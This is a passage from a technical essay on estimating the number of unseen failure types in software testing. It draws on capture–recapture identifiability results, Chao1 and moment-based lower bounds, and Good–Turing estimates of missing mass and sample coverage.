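In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006), Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied that the population size is identifiable if the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions. Three occasions are enough for the beta family. If the animals fall into at most m groups, each with its own capture probability, the population size is identifiable if and only if there are at least 2m occasions.

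In a reply published with their paper, Link gave a pair of populations, one from each of these families. With four occasions, the following two populations have the same expected visible counts.

| Expected number of animals | Two groups (capture probability 0.25 or 0.75) | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 84 | 84 |
| Caught twice | 54 | 54 |
| Caught three times | 36 | 36 |
| Caught four times | 21 | 21 |
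| Never caught | 61 | 189 |
| Total | 256 | 384 |

Each family is identifiable by itself, but the data can't show which family is right, and the choice changes the estimated total by half. Link pointed out that analysts usually choose a family for convenience.

Holzmann and colleagues had also suggested that nonparametric methods such as the jackknife might be better for someone unwilling to assume a family of distributions. Link objected that the jackknife assumes one too, but implicitly. Its expansion in powers of 1/T, which already fails for a fixed set of failure types, allows a beta distribution only if the first parameter is a whole number. There is no obvious reason why animals or failure types should meet that condition.

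Link concluded that without strong assumptions the visible counts give essentially no information about the number of unseen animals. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, called this too pessimistic because the counts do give a lower bound. In Link's pair of populations, the highest lower bound that the data support is 256, which holds for both. Mao splits the odds into a part that the data determine and a remainder that they do not constrain. For the beta population, those parts are 0.31 and 0.66. Mao's correction is fair, but Link's main point still holds because the remainder can be any size.

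A data set that Mao uses shows how large the remainder can get. In three lists from an epidemiological study, 187 people appear on one list, 56 on two and 28 on all three. A population with two groups can reproduce these counts exactly. If the group that is harder to detect has a 23% chance of appearing on any one list, 209 people are missing from all three lists. At 17% the number is 297, and at 1% it is about 5,000. All three cases fit the counts exactly.

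*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) examines the one piece of information these comparisons leave out, how much the number of animals caught varies from study to study. Both populations in Link's pair yield 195 animals on average, but the number varies more in the population of 384. A likelihood that includes the number caught therefore makes the population size formally identifiable.

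The practical gain is small. Farcomeni and Tardella simulated data from both populations and used this likelihood to identify which one each data set came from. The choice was correct in 76% of cases when the true size was 256 and 41% when it was 384, an average of 58.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also gave the method an advantage by specifying both candidate populations in full. As the population grows, the estimate from this likelihood converges to the highest lower bound that the data support, not to the true size.

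Link's result also applies to a campaign of 10,000 runs, because the number of occasions is still fixed. Two systems would have to agree on 10,000 separate sums to match exactly, so a tester needn't worry about exact matches. But near matches, such as the one between 200 and 2,000 tail types, are easy to construct and prevent the data from setting an upper limit just as exact matches would.

### Real systems have finitely many failure types

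A tester might object that this argument concerns imaginary systems with implausibly many failure types, since any real program is finite and must therefore have a finite number of ways to fail.

The theorems already account for this, since every system in the argument has a finite number of failure types, whether 250, 41,200 or 410,000. An infinite upper limit means that no finite limit is safe to state, because for any number, some possible system has more failure types than that and produces almost the same logs.

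A known maximum gives an upper limit on the number of failure types, but the test data add nothing to it. Suppose the tester defines a failure type as a faulty line of code and the program has 10,000 lines. The tester then knows before any testing that there are at most 10,000 types. Now suppose the example system had 9,750 more types, so rare that the campaign would almost certainly miss them all. This enlarged system would have 10,000 types, but its logs would be practically the same as the original's. A valid 95% upper limit must be 10,000 in at least 95% of campaigns on the enlarged system, and therefore on the original system too.

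Estimating an average raises a similar problem. Romano and Wolf, in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, recall a proof by Bahadur and Savage that no useful confidence interval for an average exists without some restriction on the data. An enormous value with a tiny chance of occurring can move the average a long way but rarely shows up in a sample. If every measurement is known to lie between 0 and 1, the problem disappears and more data give a narrower interval. For failure types, knowing a maximum number doesn't have this effect, but knowing a minimum detection probability would, because it excludes the undetectable types on which the argument depends.

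Mao gives an example in which the maximum comes from outside the data. If a study observes 20,000 injection drug users in Los Angeles, the true number lies between 20,000 and the population of the city. That upper limit comes from the census and is of little use for planning, but knowing with 95% confidence that there are at least 30,000 users would still help public health officials.

### Counting only the types that testing can reach

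Even a tester with far better information than any log contains could have trouble with the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, consider an analyst who knows, for every individual in the sample, the chance that it would appear there at all. The natural estimate counts an individual with a one-in-ten chance as ten, one with a one-in-a-hundred chance as a hundred, and so on. It is unbiased, but its mean squared error is

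S · (average of 1/P − 1)

where P is an individual's chance of appearing and the average runs over the whole population. If the values of P are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is infinite.

In the example system, each tail type in the log would add about 100 to such an estimate. A campaign finds two tail types on average but could easily find none or four, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 141 around the true total of 250. With 2,000 tail types, each one found would add about 1,000, and the standard deviation would be 1,414.

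Johndrow and colleagues propose counting only the individuals whose chance of appearing exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the example system has 50 such failure types (20 common and 30 intermediate), and it still has 50 if the tail grows from 200 types to 2,000. The estimate would have a standard deviation of about 4 for an analyst who knew each type's chance of appearing. A real tester doesn't know these chances and would do worse, particularly if many types were close to the threshold. Still, Chao1's 56 is a reasonable estimate of how many failure types have at least a 10% chance of appearing in a campaign of this length, though a very poor estimate of the total number.

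## Tighter lower bounds from more of the counts

Chao1 uses only the types seen once or twice. A tester who also uses the types seen three times, four times and so on can calculate a series of increasingly tight lower bounds, starting with Chao1. Given exact expected counts, the second bound equals 250, the true number of failure types in the example system, but it can't be calculated in most real campaigns of that size.

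### From counts to moments

In the Poisson approximation, multiplying an expected frequency count by k! leaves a simple sum:

m_k = k! · E[f_k] = Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · λ_i^k

These sums are called moments. Each type has weight e^(−λ), its chance of going unseen, so the total weight m_0 is the expected unseen count. The frequency counts supply all the other moments. For the example system, the common types contribute almost nothing, and the rest divides as follows.

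| k | Expected f_k | m_k | Part from intermediate types | Part from tail types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 209.0463 | 209.0463 | 11.0364 | 198.0100 |
| 1 | 13.0165 | 13.0165 | 11.0364 | 1.9801 |
| 2 | 5.5281 | 11.0562 | 11.0364 | 0.0198 |
| 3 | 1.8394 | 11.0366 | 11.0364 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.4598 | 11.0364 | 11.0364 | 0.000002 |

The first row is the one the tester can't see. A bound on it follows from the fact that a sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative. For any two constants c_1 and c_2,

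Σ_i e^(−λ_i) · (1 − c_1·λ_i − c_2·λ_i²)² ≥ 0

Multiplying out the square turns every power of λ into a moment:

E[f_0] ≥ 2c_1·m_1 + 2c_2·m_2 − c_1²·m_2 − 2c_1·c_2·m_3 − c_2²·m_4

This is true whatever the constants are, so the tester can choose the ones that make the right-hand side largest. If c_2 is zero, the best c_1 is m_1/m_2, which gives m_1²/m_2, or f_1²/(2 · f_2). That is Chao's bound, without the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If both constants are free, the result is the second-order bound:

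E[f_0] ≥ (m_1²·m_4 − 2·m_1·m_2·m_3 + m_2³) / (m_2·m_4 − m_3²)

In Mao and Lindsay's general formula, the k-th bound has k constants and uses the counts f_1 to f_2k. Let a be the list m_1, …, m_k, and let Γ be the k-by-k matrix with m_(i+j) in row i and column j. The bound is aᵀΓ⁻¹a. (Mao and Lindsay divide everything by the number of types seen, because they work with the odds of being unseen.) They prove that the bounds rise with k and never exceed the true value. If the types have only k different expected counts, the k-th bound equals the true value. Otherwise, the bounds approach it as k increases.

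The bound falls short by whatever remains of the sum of squares after choosing the best constants. With two constants, the expression in brackets can be zero at two values of λ. For the example system it becomes (1 − λ)(1 − 100λ), which is zero for both the intermediate and the tail types. The common types leave a remainder of less than a billionth, so the bound is 209.0 unseen types and the total is 250.

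The bounds approach the true value more slowly when the expected counts are spread out. Daley and Smith describe two populations that both produce 1,000 singletons and 500 doubletons on average. One has 2,718 species, all with λ = 1, and the other has 4,000 species whose λ values follow an exponential distribution. Chao1 estimates 1,000 unseen species in both cases, but the second population has 2,000. For that population the k-th bound is 2,000 · k/(k + 1), so the second bound is 1,333 and the third is 1,500. The tenth bound, which requires every count up to f_20, is still 9% too low.

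### Harris's version

Daley and Smith trace this approach to Bernard Harris, who in 1959 instead weighted each type by λ·e^(−λ), its chance of becoming a singleton. The total weight is then the expected number of singletons. For every singleton with expected count λ, there are on average 1/λ unseen types with the same expected count. The unseen count therefore depends on how λ varies among the singletons, and the other counts describe that variation. Among singletons, the average of λ is 2f_2/f_1, that of λ² is 6f_3/f_1, and that of λ³ is 24f_4/f_1.

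Chao1 treats every singleton as if it had the average λ. The second-order bound divides the singletons into two groups that together match all three averages. In the example system, the groups are 11.0 singletons with λ = 1 and 1.98 with λ = 0.01, which gives 11.0/1 + 1.98/0.01 = 209 unseen types.

This solution gives the smallest unseen count that matches those averages, but the averages set no upper limit. Harris had no efficient way to solve the equations for many counts. Daley and Smith solve them by Gaussian quadrature, which approximates an integral using a few well-chosen points.

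### Simpler formulas

One might hope to avoid the algebra by putting higher counts into a formula like Chao's. Puig and Kokonendji (2018), in *Non-parametric Estimation of the Number of Zeros in Truncated Count Distributions*, derived a family of such bounds for a class of count distributions that includes Poisson mixtures. As Chao and Colwell present it, the family in this notation is

E[f_0] ≥ m_r · m_v / m_(r+v)

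for any whole numbers r and v from 1 upwards. Chao's bound has r = v = 1, and Puig and Kokonendji proved that under a Poisson mixture it is the highest of them all. For the example system it gives 15.3 unseen types. Using f_1, f_2 and f_3 gives 13.0, and using only f_2 and f_4 gives 11.1. Higher counts come mostly from easier types, so they help only when combined with the singletons and doubletons, not when they replace them.

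The improved Chao estimator, iChao1, does combine them. Chiu, Chao and two co-authors published it in 2014. They estimated the error in Chao's bound by Good–Turing reasoning and added it back. For a long campaign the formula is

Ŝ_iChao1 = Ŝ_Chao1 + (f_3/(4·f_4)) · max(f_1 − f_2·f_3/(2·f_4), 0)

If all the rare types had the same expected count λ, then f_2·f_3/(2·f_4) would equal the number of singletons and f_3/(4·f_4) would equal 1/λ. The formula therefore converts any singletons in excess of f_2·f_3/(2·f_4) into an estimate of unseen types. In the paper's simulations, it always had less bias than Chao1, and it had a smaller mean squared error when abundances were fairly uneven.

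For the example system, the formula predicts 11.06 singletons, but there are 13.02. The surplus of 1.96 is almost exactly the number of singletons from the tail. However, the formula estimates λ from the types seen three and four times, which are intermediate types with λ = 1, so it adds one unseen type per surplus singleton when it should add about 100. The estimate rises from 56.3 to 58.2.

Chao and Colwell call iChao1 a lower bound, but its correction is approximate and can push the estimate above the true number of types. One example is the 35-type system on which ACE returned 40.8, which has 30 types with λ = 1 and five with λ = 8. On expected counts, Chao1 gives 34.9, iChao1 gives 37.3, and the second-order bound gives exactly 35.

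A newer method suits logs that record only whether a failure type recurred. Blasco-Moreno and Puig (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Estimation Method of the Population Size in Capture-Recapture Experiments*, compare the share of seen types that were seen at most k times with the largest share possible for a given proportion of unseen types. They repeat this for each available k and keep the highest bound. Divers on a coral reef recorded 441 fish species over 116 sessions, including 101 seen only once, and the method gives a lower bound of 481 species. It is less useful when the number of doubletons is known. On the example system, it gives a lower bound of only about 48 types, because the common types count towards the shares.

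### What noise does to the second-order bound

The second-order formula divides by m_2·m_4 − m_3², the determinant of the matrix Γ. In the example system, the determinant is 122.02 − 121.81 = 0.21. That difference contains nearly all the information the formula can use about the 200 tail types.

Suppose every expected count is exact except f_4, which is 0.47 instead of 0.46. The estimated total falls from 250 to 71. If f_4 is 0.45, the determinant is negative, which no real system could produce, and the tester has to go back to Chao1.

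Real counts are whole numbers, and in 63% of campaigns on the example system, no type appears exactly four times. The determinant is then zero or negative, so there is no second-order bound. When the bound exists, it depends heavily on chance. For a log with 41 observed types, including 13 singletons, two types seen three times and one seen four times, the estimate is 84 with four doubletons, 61 with five and 55 with six.

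The determinant calculated from real counts has a standard deviation of about 307 between campaigns, over a thousand times the 0.21 that comes from the tail. Its average is about −66, because chance variation makes the average of f_3² larger than the square of the expected f_3. A larger system would have relatively less noise, but it would need nearly six million times as many failure types of each kind for the determinant to be twice its standard deviation. No tester will have enough failure types to measure the tail's effect on the higher counts.

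### Shakespeare's vocabulary

The method has more information to use when the counts are large and λ varies more gradually. In *Estimating the number of unseen species: How many words did Shakespeare know?*, Efron and Thisted (1976) asked how many words Shakespeare knew beyond those in his works. The works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. Shakespeare used 14,376 of these only once and 4,343 twice.

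They first estimated that an amount of new writing equal to the old would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. For ten times as much new writing, the first nine frequency counts gave an estimate of 45,188, with a standard error of 3,994. Using nineteen counts reduced the largest possible underestimate by more than half, but gave an estimate of 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566, which they called useless.

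For a lower bound, they considered estimates that multiply each count f_x by a fixed weight h_x and add up the results. If the new writing is t times as long as the old, the average of such an estimate can't exceed the true number of new words provided that, for every λ above zero,

Σ_x h_x · λ^x / x! ≤ 1 − e^(−λt)

Both the estimate and these conditions are linear in the weights, so finding the weights that give the highest estimate is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For unlimited new writing, the right-hand side is 1. If the constants are fixed in advance, the moment bounds also meet this condition, because their left-hand side is 1 minus a square.

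Efron and Thisted obtained their tabulated bounds by adjusting the nine-count estimate until it met the condition. The bound for 120 times as much new writing is 42,411 words, with a standard error of 5,433. They concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he didn't use.

The moment bounds for the same data are below, with standard errors calculated by treating the counts as independent Poisson variables, as Efron and Thisted did.

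| Order | Counts used | Unseen words | Standard error | Unseen words minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chao1) | f_1, f_2 | 23,800 | 540 | 23,300 |
| 2 | f_1 to f_4 | 38,600 | 3,000 | 35,700 |
| 3 | f_1 to f_6 | 47,300 | 13,300 | 33,900 |

Each increase in order raises the bound and multiplies its standard error by about five. The second-order bound is worth the extra noise, but the third-order bound isn't, because it is lower than the second once each has its standard error subtracted.

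### The gene-sequencing case

Mao and Lindsay's gene data are closer in size to a large fuzzing campaign. Of the 1,825 genes in the 2,586 fragments, 1,434 appeared once, 253 twice, 71 three times and 33 four times. The two products in the determinant are about 401,000 and 181,000. Their difference is much larger than in the example system and about two and a half times its own standard deviation.

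The table converts Mao and Lindsay's odds into total numbers of genes. The second column uses the raw counts. The third uses a fitted model, the mixing distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. The last column gives the 5th percentile of the estimates they got by simulating 400 data sets from that model and refitting it to each one.

| Order | Raw counts | Fitted model | Lower 5% point |
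|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chao1) | 5,890 | 5,890 | 5,410 |
| 2 | 7,020 | 7,390 | 6,260 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 7,430 | 6,290 |
| 4 | 7,430 | 7,430 | 6,310 |
| 5 | 8,040 | 7,430 | 6,310 |

Mao and Lindsay report 7,392 genes, the second-order figure from the fitted model. Going from the first order to the second gives almost all the gain. The fifth bound from the raw counts is another 600 genes higher, but it relies on counts as small as one, the number of genes that appeared nine times.

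The raw second-order bound has a standard error of about 1,070 genes, so its one-sided 95% lower limit would be about 5,270, slightly below the limit for Chao1. Fitting the model first makes the bound less variable because the fit smooths the counts, but the lower 5% points in the table depend on the fitted model being right. Donoho's method does not depend on the model, and it gave a much lower limit of about 4,400.

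Mao and Lindsay also used the fitted model to test other estimators. They treated it as the truth and calculated what each estimator would give on its expected counts. Chao and Lee's coverage estimator, from which ACE developed, overstates the odds of being unseen by 46%. The ratio of types seen to coverage gives only 41% of the true odds. A later estimator by Chao and Bunge gives negative odds and a negative number of genes. The moment bounds cannot exceed the truth in this test.

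### Choosing an order

Daley and Smith raise the order only while the determinants of the moment matrices stay above a small positive threshold. This excludes impossible solutions, but noise can still produce a positive determinant and a wildly inaccurate estimate. They simulated populations of a million species in which λ took the values 10, 1 and 0.1. Their median estimate was closer to the truth than that of any other method they tried, but their largest estimates were in the hundreds of millions. Chao1's estimates were always too low, yet they had by far the smallest root mean square error in all three versions of the simulation.

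Most of the trouble comes from the smallest λ in the solution. Each singleton assigned to it counts as 1/λ unseen types, so a small error in a low λ changes the bound a lot. To limit this, Daley and Smith resample the frequency counts many times, calculate the bound for each resample and report the median. With this change, their method had the lowest error of the methods compared on simulated populations of a million immune-cell receptors whose abundances followed power laws. In two of the three populations, though, some of its estimates were above the true number, while Chao1 stayed below it.

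A tester who wants a safe minimum can do what was done for Shakespeare's vocabulary, which is to calculate a lower confidence limit for each order and check whether the higher order raises it. Reporting the highest limit makes the claim slightly too strong, so it is better to choose the order using an earlier campaign of similar size. For a log with 41 failure types, the choice will nearly always be Chao1. With thousands of singletons, the second order may be worth using, but the third rarely will be.

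## The probability of an unseen failure can be estimated when the number of types cannot

The frequency counts put no upper limit on the number of unseen failure types, but they give a fairly good estimate of those types' combined probability. In the example system, this missing mass is 0.0013 per run. The 13 singletons are enough to estimate it, and the estimate is nearly the same whether the tail has 200 types or 2,000.

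### Leaving out one run

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the number of runs:

M̂ = f_1/n

The Good–Turing estimate follows from the jackknife's first step. Deleting one of n runs shortens the list of types by f_1/n on average. This is also the average number of new types the deleted run would have revealed if it had come after the other n − 1. The first-order jackknife then extrapolates from this average to a total, which requires an assumption about how the rare types are distributed. The Good–Turing estimate omits the extrapolation, so it doesn't need that assumption.

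The expected value of the estimate is

E[f_1]/n = Σ_i p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1)

which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 runs. After the full n runs the exponent is n, so the estimate is too high on average by

Σ_i p_i² · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1)

This excess is 1/n times the expected combined probability of the singletons. If every draw produces exactly one type, that combined probability cannot exceed 1, so the bias lies between 0 and 1/n. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) give this proof in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* and show that it still works when only some outcomes, such as failures, are of interest.

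A test run can trigger several failure types or none. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same formula applies in this case, with a bias of at most W/n, where W is the average number of types per run. In the example system, W is 0.103, so the limit is 0.00001, and the actual bias is about 0.0000001.

In this setting the missing mass is an expected number of new types, so it can exceed 1. Ayed and colleagues applied the formula to genetic variants in a Yoruba sample. After sampling 20 people, they estimated that the next person would add 88 new variants, with a 95% interval of 65 to 125. After 40 people, the estimate was 27.

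### Why tail types barely disturb the estimate

A type with detection probability p adds (1 − p)^n to the expected unseen count, but only p times as much to the missing mass. Its contribution to f_1/n is almost the same as its contribution to the missing mass, so whatever a tail of rare types adds to the missing mass raises the estimate by almost the same amount.

| Group | Expected unseen types | Share of unseen types | Missing mass | Share of missing mass |
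|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 11.0 | 5% | 0.00110 | 85% |
| Tail | 198.0 | 95% | 0.00020 | 15% |

Replacing the 200 tail types with 2,000 that are ten times rarer leaves both the missing mass and its estimate at 0.0013. Mao and Lindsay's construction increases the number of failure types in the example system from 250 to 41,200, but the roughly 41,000 new types have a combined probability of about 0.000004 per run, so the missing mass rises by less than half a percent.

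The estimate can work even when the number of types is infinite. In the earlier example, where failure type i has a detection probability of 0.25/i², a million runs would produce about 443 singletons and 111 doubletons. The estimated missing mass is 0.00044, with a standard error of about 6%.

### The error in a single campaign

Being right on average doesn't make the estimate right in every campaign. If failure types occur independently of each other, the standard error is approximately

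√(f_1 + 2 · f_2) / n

For the example system, the error is 0.0005, compared with an estimate of 0.0013. The error can be larger if failure types tend to occur together, because thirteen singletons from one run provide much less information than thirteen from separate runs.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived nearly the same error formula for draws that produce exactly one type each. They also showed that, when the number of draws n is large, the mean squared error never exceeds about 0.62/n, and no other estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. With 10,000 draws, these are typical errors of 0.008 and 0.005. The mean squared error comes close to 0.62/n when there are slightly more types than draws and all types are equally likely, so that about 43% of the probability belongs to types not yet drawn.

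Good–Turing is nearly optimal for estimating the total probability of the unseen types, which is all the tester needs here. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different task, estimating a probability for every individual type. It proves that Good–Turing methods are not the best for that task and offers a better method.

A guarantee for one campaign requires a wider margin than the standard error. The first such bound, published by McAllester and Schapire in 2000, allows an error of 0.79 at 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, which is useless for a probability. Bubeck and colleagues give a much tighter one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass M satisfies

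f_1/n − 1/n − B ≤ M ≤ f_1/n + B, where B = (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

At 95% confidence, B is about 5/√n for n draws, or 0.05 for 10,000 draws. This holds for any number of types with any probabilities, but it assumes at most one failure type per run.

Ayed and colleagues' interval allows several types per run, provided they occur independently. It uses the numbers of singletons, doubletons and types seen. For the example system's expected counts, it puts the missing mass between 0 and 0.0067 with 95% confidence. The upper limit is five times the estimate, but it is finite and valid. A tester could not calculate a finite, valid 95% upper limit on the number of types from this log.

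### Small masses and logs without singletons

Bubeck and colleagues' bound is on the absolute error, so it is of little use once the missing mass is below about 1/√n. An estimate with a margin of 0.05 cannot distinguish a missing mass of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, although the difference matters to someone running the system a million times.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of the missing mass achieves a small relative error for all distributions, however large the sample. In their construction, probabilities roughly halve from one level to the next, and each level contains two types that share its probability in a ratio of 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. Sometimes a sample contains only one of the two types from the last level it reaches, and doesn't show whether that type is the more probable one. The missing mass then has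 two possible values that differ by a factor of 7/5, and an estimator has to give the same answer for both. Their lower bound on the probability of a large error is tiny, and they did not try to raise it, but it does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

The difficulty arises for light tails, in which probabilities fall quickly from one type to the next. For power-law tails, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks towards zero, even though these tails make the number of types especially hard to estimate.

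Light tails may be common in software. If the error probabilities in NASA's program D3 kept falling by the same factor indefinitely, campaigns of any length would average about 1.2 singletons. The standard error would always be larger than the estimate, and about a quarter of campaigns would have no singletons.

In those campaigns the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though some risk remains. A failure type with a detection probability of 0.0003 per run has a 5% chance of going undetected for 10,000 runs. This is an example of the rule of three used in medicine, by which a 95% upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials is about 3/n.

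The rule applies to one event chosen in advance, but a tester wants a limit that covers every unseen type at once. Painsky (2022, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*) derives such a limit for draws that each produce one type. With 10,000 draws, the limit is 0.00099, or about 10/n, however many types exist.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a run can trigger several types. It proves that if the number of types is unlimited, no useful limit can be fixed in advance from n alone, and it constructs limits calculated from the data.

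At most W/u types can have a detection probability above u, and each goes unseen with probability at most e^(−nu). The chance of missing one or more of them is therefore at most (W/u) · e^(−nu). Based on the log, W is very probably below 0.11 in the example system. With u = 0.0008, the chance is under 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that no unseen type occurs more often than once in 1,250 runs.

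This limit adds information because the missing mass, as Colombi and colleagues point out, does not distinguish many extremely rare types from one moderately common type. A missing mass of 0.0002 could come from 200 tail types or from a single type that the campaign missed by chance.

### A proposed upper bound on users' risk

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply f_1/n to software releases. They argue that a release decision should depend on how many users will encounter a new defect, not on how many defects remain. Ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. If the data come from beta testers rather than machine-generated inputs, a defect's detection probability reflects how people use the software, so the developer doesn't need a separate model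 of usage.

That is a good reason to prefer the missing mass to a count. The paper goes further and calls f_1/n a conservative upper bound, because some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to appear once, and the formula counts them all as evidence of unseen ones. On average, the estimate is at least as high as the true value. But a release decision relies on one sample, and the paper's simulation, with 20 equally likely defects and one defect per encounter, shows how often a single estimate is at least that high.

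| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 89% |

A 95% upper bound would have to equal or exceed the true value in at least 95% of samples. At 25 encounters, the estimate exceeds the true value by only 0.016 on average, while the typical error in a single sample is about 0.15, so the estimate is too low almost as often as it is high enough.

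The 89% in the last row comes almost entirely from samples in which all 20 defects had appeared. This happened in about 89% of the samples, and any estimate would have been high enough because the missing mass was zero. In the other samples, at least one defect with a probability of 0.05 was missing. The estimate reaches 0.05 only with at least five singletons, and the average number was about 0.6, so it was too low in nearly all of these samples.

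Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin from the known error bounds. They also say the method is most informative for small samples, but the general margin is then so large that, with 25 encounters, Bubeck and colleagues' upper limit on the probability exceeds 1.

The estimate also depends on the denominator. In the paper's model every draw produces one defect, so n counts encounters with defects and leaves out users who meet none. In the example system, 13 singletons among about 1,030 encounters means that about 1.3% of failures are of a new type, but the chance that a run produces a new type of failure is 0.13%. A developer who wants the risk per user has to divide by the number of users, including those who met no defects.

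The paper also claims that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, because only users who get past the first can reach the second. This is true as long as the software does not change. Suppose 30% of beta testers hit a crash when they open a menu, and a second defect lies behind it. The crash is not a singleton, because many testers hit it, and the hidden defect adds nothing to the estimate. Once developers fix the crash, up to 30% of users could hit the second defect. A new estimate has to come from testing the repaired version.

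Finally, the data must record how many users each defect affected. Public bug trackers usually list a defect once, however many people encountered it, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash reports.

### Comparing campaigns at equal coverage

Sample coverage is 100% minus the unseen types' share of the total detection probability. In the example system that share is 1.3%, so coverage is 98.7%, although completeness is only 16%.

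Ecologists use coverage to compare places that they have sampled unequally. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, estimate it with a refined version of the Good–Turing formula. For N individuals, the estimate is

C = 1 − (f_1/N) · (N − 1) · f_1 / ((N − 1) · f_1 + 2 · f_2)

The last factor removes the small upward bias in f_1/N by allowing for the probability of the singletons. For test logs, N in f_1/N becomes the total number of triggerings, and N − 1 becomes n − 1, where n is the number of runs. In the example system, the correction is less than one part in 10,000. In the Australian bird survey, it lowers the expected number of new species in the next count from 0.75 to 0.69.

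Chao and Jost apply the method to beetles from two forest sites in Costa Rica. Collectors found 140 species among 976 beetles in young forest and 112 among 237 in old forest. The young-forest sample is four times as large, so its higher species count doesn't show that the young forest is richer. The usual remedy is rarefaction, which calculates how many species a random subset of the larger sample would contain. A random subset of 237 young-forest beetles would have about 70 species, so the old forest is 1.6 times as rich.

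Comparing samples of equal size can still be unfair because, as Chao and Jost note, a sample large enough to describe a simple community may be too small to describe a rich one. The sample of 237 beetles from the old forest has a coverage of only 65%. In the young forest, a sample of 56 beetles reaches the same coverage, with about 31 species. At equal coverage, the old forest is therefore 3.6 times as rich.

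For a test log, the expected number of types in a random selection of m of the n runs is

S(m) = S_obs − Σ_i C(n − X_i, m) / C(n, m)

where the sum runs over the types seen and each term is the chance that the selection contains none of the X_i runs that triggered type i.

Suppose a tester runs the example system and then a new version, 20,000 times each. The new version has the same 250 failure types, but the new test generator triggers each one half as often.

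| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Types seen | 49.9 | 41.0 |
| Coverage | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Runs needed for 98.7% coverage | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Types seen at 98.7% coverage | 41.0 | 41.0 |

The new version appears to have fewer failure types when campaigns of equal length are compared, but the difference disappears when they are compared at equal coverage, because the method compensates for the weaker generator as it would for a shorter campaign.

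Comparing systems at equal coverage does not compensate for a missing tail. Without its 200 tail types, the example system reaches 98.9% coverage after 10,000 runs, with 39 types seen. The full system needs about 11,950 runs to reach the same coverage, with 43 types seen. The full system therefore appears to have 1.1 times as many types, when it actually has 5 times as many. The tail makes up only 0.2% of the total detection probability, so it has little effect on a comparison at 98.9% coverage.

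Chao and Colwell recommend such comparisons whether or not the richness estimate is biased low. This is reasonable as long as the tester presents the result as comparing the types that account for a given share of failures, not all the types that exist.

Coverage is also a risky stopping rule, because common failures dominate it. The example campaign would reach 95% coverage after about 770 runs, with 22 of the 250 types found. If the 20 common types were twice as easy to trigger, coverage after 10,000 runs would rise from 98.7% to 99.4%, even though the same types would remain unseen. Colombi and colleagues found in simulations that coverage rules can end sampling too early, or require far more of it when errors in the data create false rare types. A tester should therefore report the missing mass per run alongside any coverage figure.

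### When the number of types still matters

The missing mass is often enough to decide whether to continue testing. At 0.0013 per run, finding the next new failure type will take about 770 runs on average, and the tester can compare that effort with the value of finding it. Testers can also use the missing mass to choose where to test next. Bubeck and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly picks, from several test generators, the one with the highest upper limit on its missing mass. They designed it for power grids, where operators have only minutes to find the few equipment faults that could cause a collapse.

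The missing mass also limits how many new types to expect in further runs. A type with probability p has at most an m · p chance of appearing in m runs, so the expected number of new types is at most m times the missing mass. For another 10,000 runs of the example system, this upper bound is 13, and the actual expected number is 9. Using the upper end of Ayed and colleagues' interval, the tester could state with 95% confidence that the expected number is at most 67.

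This limit becomes too loose to be useful over a long deployment. The table compares three versions of the example system, each with the same 10,000 test runs followed by a million runs in deployment.

| | No tail types | 200 tail types | 2,000 tail types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass after testing | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Unseen types after testing | 11 | 209 | 2,009 |
| Failures from unseen types in a million runs | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
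| Different unseen types that appear | 11 | 136 | 201 |

The missing mass correctly predicts the number of failures if nobody repairs anything. But developers have to diagnose and fix each type separately, so their work depends on how many types appear. Eleven repairs would fix everything in the first system, while the second would need 136 repairs and still have more than 70 types left. If developers fixed each type as soon as it appeared, users would experience one failure for each type that appeared.

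The missing mass also does not account for severity. A spelling mistake in a menu and the loss of a customer's data count equally if they are equally likely. A tester can partly correct for this by counting only severe failures. Bubeck and colleagues' result allows this restriction, so the number of severe singletons divided by n estimates the probability of a new severe failure.

Severe failures are often so rare that the log contains none. The estimate is then zero, and the tester has to use the rule of three instead. After 10,000 runs without a severe failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one is 0.0003 per run, which would allow about 300 severe failures in a million runs.

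## Assumptions that turn the lower bound into an estimate

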